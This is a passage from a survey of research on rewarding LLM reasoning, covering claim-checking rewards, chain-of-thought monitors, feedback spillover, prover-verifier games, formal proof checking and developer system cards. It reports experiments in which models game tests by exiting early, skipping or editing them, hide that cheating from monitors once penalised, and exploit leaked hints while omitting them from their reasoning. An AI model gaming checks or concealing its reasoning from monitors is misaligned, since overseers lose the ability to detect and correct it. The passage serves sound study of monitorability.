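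Some evidence suggests that scoring the whole chain of thought can discourage faithful reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Chua and Evans on reward models that do this. For every model and cue tested, this kind of training favoured unfaithful responses over faithful ones. The survey attributes this to a fluent, confident rationalisation scoring better than an honest record that includes a cue such as "the professor said A". Models trained on outcomes mentioned cues more often. These findings concern general judgements of the text. A scorer that checked each step for truth might behave differently, since an honest mention of a cue is true.

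Still, a step scorer cannot distinguish trace 4 from trace 1, so it could improve faithfulness only indirectly, for example if practice at writing correct steps led the model to rely on them. None of these experiments checks for this effect by rewarding correct steps and then testing the model with hints of a kind it never saw in training.

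## Experiments that supervise the full reasoning, a summary, or only the answer

In December 2025, Wang and colleagues tested rewards that covered every claim in the reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, or only the answer. They measured whether the answers were factually accurate, but not whether the reasoning or the summary was faithful.

### Checking every claim, a summary or the answer

They trained two models, MiMo-7B from the Chinese company Xiaomi and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, on trivia questions, maths problems and questions that call for long answers. For a long answer, the reward was

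$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

Here $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if a language model judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise. The term $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the text is garbled or repetitive, and $p_{\text{density}}$ runs from 0 for a rich answer to 1 for a bare one.

Even with the penalty for bare answers, a model can score higher by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with five claims is then fully supported 77% of the time, and one with 15 claims 46% of the time. Even after the full penalty, the five-claim answer scores 0.57 on average, compared with 0.46 for the 15-claim answer. Both models learned to make fewer claims. On questions about a supplied document, MiMo went from about 14 claims per response to about six.

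Checking every claim in the reasoning improved scores on Facts Grounding, a benchmark that compares answers with a supplied document, but lowered them on LongFact, which has open questions and no supplied document. Wang and colleagues dropped the method because of these mixed scores and its cost, so their main results compare only the other two rewards. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Measure | MiMo, before | MiMo, answer | MiMo, summary | Qwen, before | Qwen, answer | Qwen, summary |
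|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding, responses fully supported | 35.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 47.1 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| FactScore, responses fully supported | 1.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| FactScore, claims supported | 19.1 | 32.7 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 52.2 | 75.7 |
| LongFact, responses fully supported | 32.0 | 43.0 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| TriviaQA, right answers | 36.5 | 43.3 | 45.9 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 45.4 |
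| TriviaQA, wrong answers | 61.5 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 65.9 | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 51.1 | 12.4 | 14.2 | 70.6 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Unanswerable maths, correctly declined | 40.6 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 5.5 | 78.1 | 74.2 |
| AIME 2024, right answers | 49.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 62.5 |

In the main results from Wang and colleagues, rewarding only the answer raised MiMo from 35% to 82% and Qwen from 47% to 82% on Facts Grounding, slightly more than rewarding the summary did. Across the three long-answer benchmarks and two models, the answer reward produced more responses that were fully supported in four of six comparisons. It also led to fewer wrong answers in all four comparisons on short questions. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' claims that the summary is the more balanced choice and that rewarding only the answer brought marginal gains on Facts Grounding and FactScore.

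The summary reward has advantages too. Both models gave more right answers to short questions with it, and Qwen kept more of its ability at competition maths. Much of the difference seems to come from how often the models declined to answer. On TriviaQA, Qwen answered 60% of the questions after training with the answer reward, and 69% of those answers were right. After training with the summary reward, it answered 74%, and 61% of those answers were right. The answer reward is therefore the better choice for this model if a developer minds wrong answers more than missing ones.

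Refusals also inflate the scores for long answers, because a response with no claims counts as fully supported. When people read the FactScore responses, they found that the trained Qwen models had declined about 30% of the questions. If that rate is right, only about 14 of Qwen's 44 points came from answers that made claims and got them all right. FactScore and LongFact had 100 questions each, so a gap of one or two points means little. On Facts Grounding, the language model that checked the final results had also supplied the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from fitting that model's judgments.

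Overall, the tables give no clear reason to pay for the extra summary.

### False statements on the way to a right answer

Tentative statements may have misled the judge of the full reasoning, but ignoring them would also cause a problem, according to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026), because rewarding the answer also reinforces any false facts in the reasoning. In the paper's example, a model first places Mount Everest in Arizona, then takes that back and correctly answers "Mount Everest".

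The researchers trained six open models, rewarding only their answers. They took false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, turned each one into a multiple-choice question, and tracked how often the model chose the false option during training. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points after the model had received a reward for the response. For false statements on questions outside the training set, it rose by 0.17 points. Choosing an option in a test is different from making the claim unprompted in conversation, but the models also assigned the rewarded false statements a higher probability when given only the original question.

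Retracting a statement made almost no difference, as the scores for retracted and unretracted statements were within 0.2 points of each other in every model. The effect was generally stronger on harder questions. This may be because the advantage formula gives a right answer a larger advantage when right answers are rare, which reinforces everything in its reasoning more strongly. If one response in eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, but if six are right, each of them gets about 0.58.

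This gives developers a reason to supervise the reasoning on factual questions, since 25% to 55% of its sentences contained a false claim. But it also makes the supervision harder to design, because a judge that penalises every false sentence would discourage the model from trying out ideas and correcting itself, which helps with maths and code. If the judge instead ignores false statements that the model later retracts, those statements would stay in the reasoning, and Atmakuru and Goyal found that models learn them despite the retractions.

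### A monitor of the reasoning, used first to watch and then to reward

A provider may care more about signs that the model is cheating than about false facts. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the best-known experiment on this. OpenAI watched a reasoning model, its most advanced at the time, during training on coding tasks. The model had discovered two ways of passing tests without doing the work, one that ended the program before all the tests had run and one that skipped them.

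The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored. One version read only the stronger model's actions and outputs, and the other also read its reasoning. The researchers could easily find both types of cheating afterwards by searching for fixed strings, so they could count the cases each version had missed.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both combined | Flags that matched either type |
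|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5%. The last column understates how reliable the flags were, because both monitors checked for any kind of cheating and some of their other flags were justified. These figures cover one model, two simple hacks and a monitor from early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well monitoring works on current models. They do show that the reasoning contained a great deal of evidence that was not obvious from the actions.

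Baker and colleagues then put the monitor's verdict into the reward. They used a less advanced model and tasks on which it could edit the tests, although its instructions told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one once the researchers undid the model's edits. The monitor read only the reasoning. When the reward did not include the monitor's verdict, the model cheated more and more, but by halfway through training the monitor was catching nearly all of the cheating.

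With the verdict in the reward, the model had to pass the tests and also avoid a flag. The result depended on how long the training went on:

| | Reward for passing tests | Reward for passing tests and avoiding a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Fewer genuine solutions | More genuine solutions, and no more cheating |
| Late in training | Frequent cheating, nearly all of it flagged | Less cheating, but still a substantial amount, and almost none of it flagged |

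At low optimisation, supervising the reasoning was better. At high optimisation, it still gave more genuine solutions and less cheating overall, but the monitor became useless. The researchers could see this only because they had built tasks on which they could detect cheating without the monitor. A developer without such a check would see the model almost never trigger the monitor and might conclude that the cheating had stopped.

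They also tried using the monitor to filter solutions, without training on the results. The system sampled up to 32 solutions, stopping when the monitor accepted one. The share of accepted solutions that cheated stayed low throughout for the model trained only to pass tests, but began to climb about a quarter of the way through training for the model trained against the monitor. Ye and colleagues similarly got better accuracy when they used a step scorer to select solutions than when they used the same scorer in the reward. But filtering only helps if the model still produces honest solutions. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 attempts from the model trained only to pass tests.

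The experiment's designers point out that the monitor used in the reward saw only the reasoning, and that a monitor that also saw the actions would catch hacks this simple more easily. More complicated cheating might also be harder to carry out without reasoning about it openly. Lighter exposure of the reasoning to grading may do less harm. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (Carroll, Korbak and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of monitorability after OpenAI accidentally graded some chains of thought in later training.

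Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if that means a slightly less capable or more expensive model. They suggest that supervising only part of the reasoning might keep some of the benefits of process supervision, but they did not test this. They also warn that rules for the output could affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

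### Why an output reward reaches the reasoning

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, tested that warning. The work, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from the standard formula for reinforcement learning. For a question $x$, a model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ first writes reasoning $c$ and then an output $o$. The probability of the whole response is a product:

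$$\pi(c, o \mid x) = \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(o \mid x, c)$$

Training tries to increase the average reward. If the reward $R(o)$ depends only on the output, the gradient, which gives the direction in which training changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(o)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(o \mid x, c)\big)\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $R(o)$ multiplies both terms. The term with $\pi(c \mid x)$ makes the model more likely to write reasoning that precedes a well-rewarded output, which is one way feedback spillover can happen.

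In the ticket example, suppose the model always copies £30 from the answer key. It gets a reward of 1 for the right answer and loses 1 if the output mentions the key. Half of its chains of thought mention the key. When they do, the output also mentions it 60% of the time, so the average reward is 0.4. When they don't, the output mentions it 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.9. The overall average is 0.65, which gives reasoning that omits the key an advantage of 0.25 (before any scaling) and reasoning that mentions it an advantage of −0.25. Training therefore favours reasoning that leaves out the key, although the model keeps copying from it.

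Training on the answer could also affect the reasoning because the model uses the same weights to generate both. This applies even if the update used only the part with $\pi(o \mid x, c)$. A model that learns not to mention the key in its answers may become less likely to mention it anywhere.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each route. To deal with the shared weights, they use separate models for the reasoning and the output, a design known as "mind and face" and one of the partial designs described earlier. To deal with the other route, they split the reward into a part for the task and a penalty on the output, and apply the penalty only to the output. They call this reward targeting. With both remedies, the update becomes

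$$R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{mind}}(c \mid x) + (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{penalty}})\,\nabla \log \pi_{\text{face}}(o \mid x, c)$$

In the ticket example, both kinds of reasoning earn a task reward of 1, so the reasoning model has no incentive to drop the key. But the method works only if the developer can separate the two parts of the reward. There is no obvious way to split a single rating from a person who liked an answer partly because it was correct and partly for its tone.

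### Three tasks and two remedies

The experiments compared training with no penalty, with a penalty on the output, and with that penalty plus one or both remedies. No run rewarded or penalised the reasoning directly. Each result is an average over ten runs.

In the terminal task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had randomised the expected answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to open the program and read it. Some runs penalised outputs containing the word "verifier", the name for the checking program. In others, a language model judge penalised any mention of having read the code. Under either penalty, the model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the program less often. With both remedies in place, the penalties no longer reduced these mentions, and the reward stayed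 high.

In an earlier version of this task with the smaller Qwen3-4B, runs with the judge's penalty solved 11 percentage points fewer tasks than runs without it. A single run four times as long did somewhat better, solving 87% of the tasks, and by then the judge found almost no mention of the code in the reasoning. The lower success rate in the short runs may therefore have been temporary, though one run is weak evidence.

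The polynomial task is harder to interpret. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to differentiate a polynomial and factor the result, and it lost reward if its output contained the fully expanded derivative. The prompt included examples of the product rule, which avoids the expanded form, but the model did not use this method before training. After training with the penalty, the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning as well. The two remedies together restored most of it at the same level of reward.

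As a reader pointed out, this hardly counts as obfuscation, because the supposed misbehaviour is writing the expanded derivative, and a model hasn't done that if the derivative isn't in the text. The researchers agreed, and now treat the task as evidence that an output penalty can greatly change how a model reasons, not as a case of concealment. This change in reasoning is still feedback spillover, and it might matter to a developer who wants the penalty to affect only the wording of the answer.

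In the third task, Qwen3-4B received questions whose "correct" answers were chosen at random, so it could do well only by following a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. The model continued to use the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning. Each of the two remedies kept the hint visible to a monitor but reduced the reward, and using both brought the reward close to zero.

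That result qualifies the claim in the paper's abstract that the remedies achieve a "Pareto improvement", meaning that they improve monitorability or performance without worsening the other. The claim holds for the terminal and polynomial tasks but fails for the hints, because a model that no longer does its task is not a useful alternative even if it reasons openly. Since nobody has explained why the combination failed there, a developer cannot assume that it would work on a new task.

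### When the output reward is simply wrong

The terminal and hint experiments penalised the model for admitting something. Yan and Hewitt (2026) used no such penalty in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained models with rewards that were based only on the output but favoured something other than what the prompt asked for. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the reward went to responses that exceeded it. In another, the model had to judge two responses that people had liked equally, and it earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, a coding task, a solution earned the reward only if it passed some of the tests and failed others.

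For comparison, they trained the same three models with correct rewards. The models with faulty rewards showed the behaviour those rewards favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the models with correct rewards. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. On the length task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, but the response was sometimes three times that length. On some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words.

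A stronger monitor helped only a little, and only where the reasoning contained a clue, such as a long list of topics for a supposedly short answer. The problem also did not depend on an open conflict between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two of the three models and rose for the other. They attribute the problem to models reasoning about what the prompt contains. The reward shapes what a model does, but nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to write about the reward.

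This suggested a remedy in which, after a first training run, another model looks at a sample of outputs and their rewards and suggests what the reward seems to favour. The developer then starts a new run, puts that description in the prompt for half of the samples, and trains the model on the resulting responses as if the prompt had not contained it. With this method, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking cases, up from 18%. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the method makes hacking easier to detect but does not eliminate it. It also caused false alarms on correctly trained models, especially on the judging task.

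These rewards were deliberately perverse, and a real developer would probably notice a model that wrote three times its word limit. But all real rewards have some faults, and a provider that supervises only the output relies on the reasoning to reveal them, which it usually failed to do in these experiments.

### Penalising only a summary

A 2026 follow-up to the spillover work tested whether the effect carries over to tasks outside the training. Its design resembles a provider's practice of hiding the reasoning and showing a summary. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B wrote private reasoning, then a summary for the user, then an answer to a multiple-choice question. Each question came with leaked information that the model was told to ignore, such as a user's mistaken belief or the scores a grader would give. Training rewarded the answer that the leak favoured. A language model overseer penalised any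 admission of using the leak, in some runs when it appeared in the reasoning and in others only when it appeared in the summary.

The researchers had four sets of such questions. They trained on three, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested on the fourth. They repeated this with each set left out in turn and with four random seeds. Another test used medical questions in which the user stated a false and dangerous belief, a subject that never came up in training.

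When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models exploited the leaks almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of it, both on the training tasks and on tasks they had not trained on. When the penalty applied only to the summary, the models again exploited leaks on new tasks and often didn't mention them in their reasoning, although the reward was never based on the reasoning. In one medical case, the model recommended essential oils for a burn, as the user wanted, and claimed in its reasoning to be unsure about basic first aid.

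So keeping a reward away from the private reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative, even on subjects the reward did not cover. But the evidence is still thin. Both models are small and from the same family. The tasks make the leak easy to find and reward the model for using it, which a developer would try to avoid. The published graphs show the clearest of the four runs, so they illustrate that this can happen but not how often.

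Special tags marked the leaked information in training, so the models might have learned a rule about the tags. To check this, the researchers rewrote the held-out questions as ordinary prose and tested the Qwen3-8B model trained with a penalty on its reasoning. The concealment carried over to two of the four question sets but not to the set about users' beliefs, and the results on the remaining set were mixed.

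Wang and colleagues rewarded summaries for making true claims and did not penalise the model for revealing anything, so these results should not be used to judge their summaries. The gradient still passes from the summary to the reasoning, but the behaviour it encourages depends on what is rewarded. A provider that rates summaries for being reassuring or inoffensive is closer to the follow-up's set-up than one that checks their facts.

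### Tasks that need the written reasoning

The leaks in the follow-up and the professor's hint were all easy to use without writing anything down. When a task is too hard to do without writing, a model may be unable to leave out its real reasons, as Anthropic suggested about its hint experiments. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found support for this in 2025, when models had difficulty evading a monitor on tasks that required the reasoning. They argue that on easier tasks, the text may be a justification that the model adds afterwards. Drori and colleagues accept this and say that their own results don't contradict it.

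In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) accept part of the argument but argue that a model may need the chain of thought to reach its answer without needing it for what the monitor is looking for. They gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details. They kept only the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, which rules out the reasoning being only a justification added afterwards.

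Then they removed one detail at a time and sampled the answers again. If $p_{\text{with}}$ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the detail and $p_{\text{without}}$ the rate without it, then

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the detail must have influenced. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% of the time without it. The detail then influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, and the reasoning should cite it as a reason at least that often. If the reasoning does so in only 5% of the correct answers, it reveals at most a quarter of the influence.

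For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses in these cases, and a note about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never cited either as a reason. To test whether the model had considered these details only at the end, the researchers inserted the detail at the point where the reasoning had settled on an answer and left the earlier text unchanged. This produced only 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the note, so most of the influence had passed through the reasoning without being cited there. Zaman and Srivastava had argued that hints can act this way.

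Bürger and colleagues found omissions of this kind without training any model to hide anything. They studied harmless details and models of up to 31 billion parameters, and they assumed that a detail with a measurable effect deserves a mention. A slight shift towards one diagnosis is different from a plan to cheat. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning, which would include a complicated plan but not a quick look at an answer key.

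## Experiments that verify a written solution and leave the private reasoning unchecked

A provider that wants to leave the private reasoning alone can have the model think privately, then write a solution containing every step a reader needs. Checkers grade only the solution during training. Users also see only the solution, so they can check the reasons for an answer without seeing the private reasoning.

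Such a solution can look just like a reasoning summary, but a summary has to report accurately what the model wrote while thinking, while a solution only has to justify the answer. In the ticket example, the text "5 × 8 = 40, and 40 − 10 = 30" would be a false summary of trace 2 but a good solution.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

The idea grew out of an OpenAI experiment on school maths. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

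The researchers then set up a game between a large prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trains the prover against it. In the version that worked best, the reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem:

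$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A helpful prover gains reward only for a correct solution that is more convincing than its average attempt, and it loses reward for a convincing wrong one.

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The method was sensitive to the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, became unstable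 at a ten-thousandth, and produced accurate but hard-to-follow solutions when the two were equal.

Training for clearer solutions reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover answered about 60% of the questions correctly, compared with about 80% for the model trained on answers alone. They suspected that their design exaggerated the loss because it trained the chain of thought itself to be easy to check. They proposed letting the model think freely and training a second model to turn its work into a clear solution. This would also avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought. They feared that such pressure might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

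Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this with older, smaller models. They trained a solver to produce correct answers, fixed its weights, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator. Their version of OpenAI's original prover-verifier game reached 22.3%.

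The tax had almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, so they showed that rewriting preserves accuracy but not that it helps readers. The translator is also meant to keep the solver's answer whether or not it is right, and it did so 99.8% of the time. It therefore wrote up a wrong answer for about 43% of the problems, and users would depend on the verifier to catch these errors.

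### DeepSeekMath-V2

School maths problems have short answers that a program can compare with the right one, but a proof has no such answer, so someone or something has to judge the argument. In November 2025, DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs, then used it to train another model to write them (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*).

DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a proof verifier, starting from 17,503 contest problems. Experts graded a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s' - s|$, provided that it uses the right format.

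Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if it invented the flaw it reports. So the experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also did the grading for that comparison, so some of the rise may reflect its own quirks.

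The proof generator has to write a proof and then assess it by the same rules. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. For a response in the right format, the new reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the grade for the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof has a fatal flaw, so $s = 0$. A generator that gives itself 1 earns nothing, while one that identifies the flaw accurately can earn 0.24. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Admitting a failure therefore pays better than denying it, but repairing the proof before answering pays much more.

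As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new graded proofs to keep up. Shao, Luo and colleagues automated this grading. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and whenever an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the fault is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, it gets a score of 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This process replaced all human grading in the last two rounds of training.

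For the hardest problems, the system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the reported faults, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematical experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These expert grades are better evidence than DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

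Passing 64 checks is strong evidence only if the checks don't all miss the same flaws. If each check had an independent 5% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time. But if the verifier can never detect that kind of flaw, the proof will pass however many checks the system runs.

The verifier received only the problem and the finished solution. The results therefore show that rewarding written proofs can produce rigorous ones, but not whether the private reasoning became more accurate or more candid. Feedback spillover could have changed it in either direction.

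### Written steps that a program can prove

A proof checker doesn't have a model judge's blind spots, but it can only check proofs written in a formal language. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write a proof after its reasoning in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Few of the proofs passed, and those that did were often a single generic command that left the proving to Lean's automatic tools and had little connection to the model's reasoning.

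In their less demanding alternative, the model thinks first, then writes a list of small steps. Each step gives a conclusion in logical notation, the rule it applies, and the premises or earlier steps it depends on, of which there must be fewer than five. A prover then checks whether each conclusion follows. The model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, but only 0.3 if the answer is right and a step fails. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1.

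The table gives results on logic puzzles. "Sound" is the share of all responses that had both a right answer and valid reasoning, according to a language model judge.

| What the reward checks | Hard puzzles, right | Hard puzzles, sound | Harder new puzzles, right | Harder new puzzles, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Answer and a full Lean proof | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
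| Answer and listed steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Checking the listed steps more than tripled the share of sound responses without reducing accuracy. The answer-only model often relied on what sounded plausible. In one puzzle, it concluded that a character was selfless because she was not self-centred, which the premises didn't establish.

The size of the improvement is less certain. When Chen and colleagues read ten outputs from each model to check the judge, they found invalid deductions in five from the step-checked model and eight from the answer-only model. Ten outputs per model are too few to overturn the results in the table, but they suggest a smaller gap. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the listed steps may not cover all of the reasoning. They use "reasoning path" loosely, so it is unclear whether the judge found the private thinking, the listed steps, or both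 to be sound.

More recent work lets the model use the checker while it is still working. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write logical programs, run them through the Z3 solver and repair them using its feedback. It trains on successful attempts only if they are also non-trivial and grounded. These conditions matter because a program can run without errors and still prove nothing relevant to the question.

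### A checked theorem with unread drafts

In September 2026, OpenAI used the same separation between drafts and proof on a famous open problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and wrote around 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

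That is more text than anyone could read, but people can know the theorem is true without reading it. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Anyone can run the check without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

The Lean check does not cover the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared that paper with the Lean proof and found that they differ. One estimate in the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function by using $m + 4$ derivatives of another, while the closest result in Lean needs $m + 5$. The Lean version is weaker and has a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues say the paper needs the same review as any other, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

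They use a much simpler theorem to show how this can mislead. The theorem states that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. This factoring is wrong because at $x = 0$ the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. If a provider showed users the original argument with a note that Lean had verified it, the users would be reading a false proof, even though the theorem is true.

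Lean can confirm only that a theorem holds as stated, so mathematicians also have to decide whether it answers the question they cared about. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

The origin of the ideas is also in dispute, and the Lean check cannot settle it because the result would be the same wherever the ideas came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.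 It cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

### What each check establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A program that contains a table of the expected results and fails on other inputs |
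| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | A false written proof, if a translator silently repairs it |
| Source check | The supplied source supports each claim | A total of £25 for the five tickets, if the source is an old price list that gives £7 each |
| Model judge | The judge found no serious fault | A maths solution that turns the words of the problem into the wrong equation |

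The first and last examples come from experiments in which models that Jia and colleagues trained to repair code learned to write such tables, and OpenAI's sneaky prover produced a wrong equation that its verifier rated highly. Only the proof checker can completely settle a general claim, and only for the formal statement it receives.

Even a perfect check of a solution shows that the answer is right, not why the model gave it. In trace 4, the model could follow its copied answer with a flawless solution that would pass every check.

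For some uses, it doesn't matter that the private reasoning is unchecked. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the checked proof, whatever inspired it. The same is true of a timetable that has to satisfy a fixed list of constraints, or a program with a proof that covers everything its users need from it. Kirchner and colleagues argue that correctness is more important than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. This is reasonable when the check covers everything at stake.

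Checking only the written solution often misses problems in how the model reached it. A developer who tests a model with exam questions will overestimate its ability if it copied the answers, even though all of them are right. An agent may deliver an accurate report after reading files it had no permission to open. And when many correct answers exist, a check can't explain why the model chose one over another. A model might write a working program that depends on one company's paid service when a free one would have worked, and the tests would pass in both cases.

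Most advice, forecasts and medical diagnoses cannot be checked completely. Source checks can confirm that a cited guideline exists, and a model judge can look for gaps in the argument, but neither can establish that a diagnosis is right. The reasons that led the model to the diagnosis therefore become part of the evidence. A well-written argument for a thyroid diagnosis could leave out the influence of the patient's sex, as the reasoning in the experiments by Bürger and colleagues usually did. A doctor who checked every sentence would have no way of noticing the omission.

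## What developers report about the hidden reasoning of their own models

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers could read everything the model wrote and knew exactly how its reward worked. Outsiders have neither advantage with the leading commercial models, so they depend on what developers publish, mainly in risk reports and system cards (the documents that accompany a new model). Even invited testers may see only part of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to study Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5, an older model.

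Developers' reports cover real systems trained at full scale, which experiments on small open models cannot. But each company decides what to measure and publish, and successive models differ in so many ways that a change between them rarely has one identifiable cause. When a company admits a problem, the admission deserves more trust than a reassurance would, because the company had a reason not to mention the problem.

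### Reasoning exposed to the reward at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic admitted in its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

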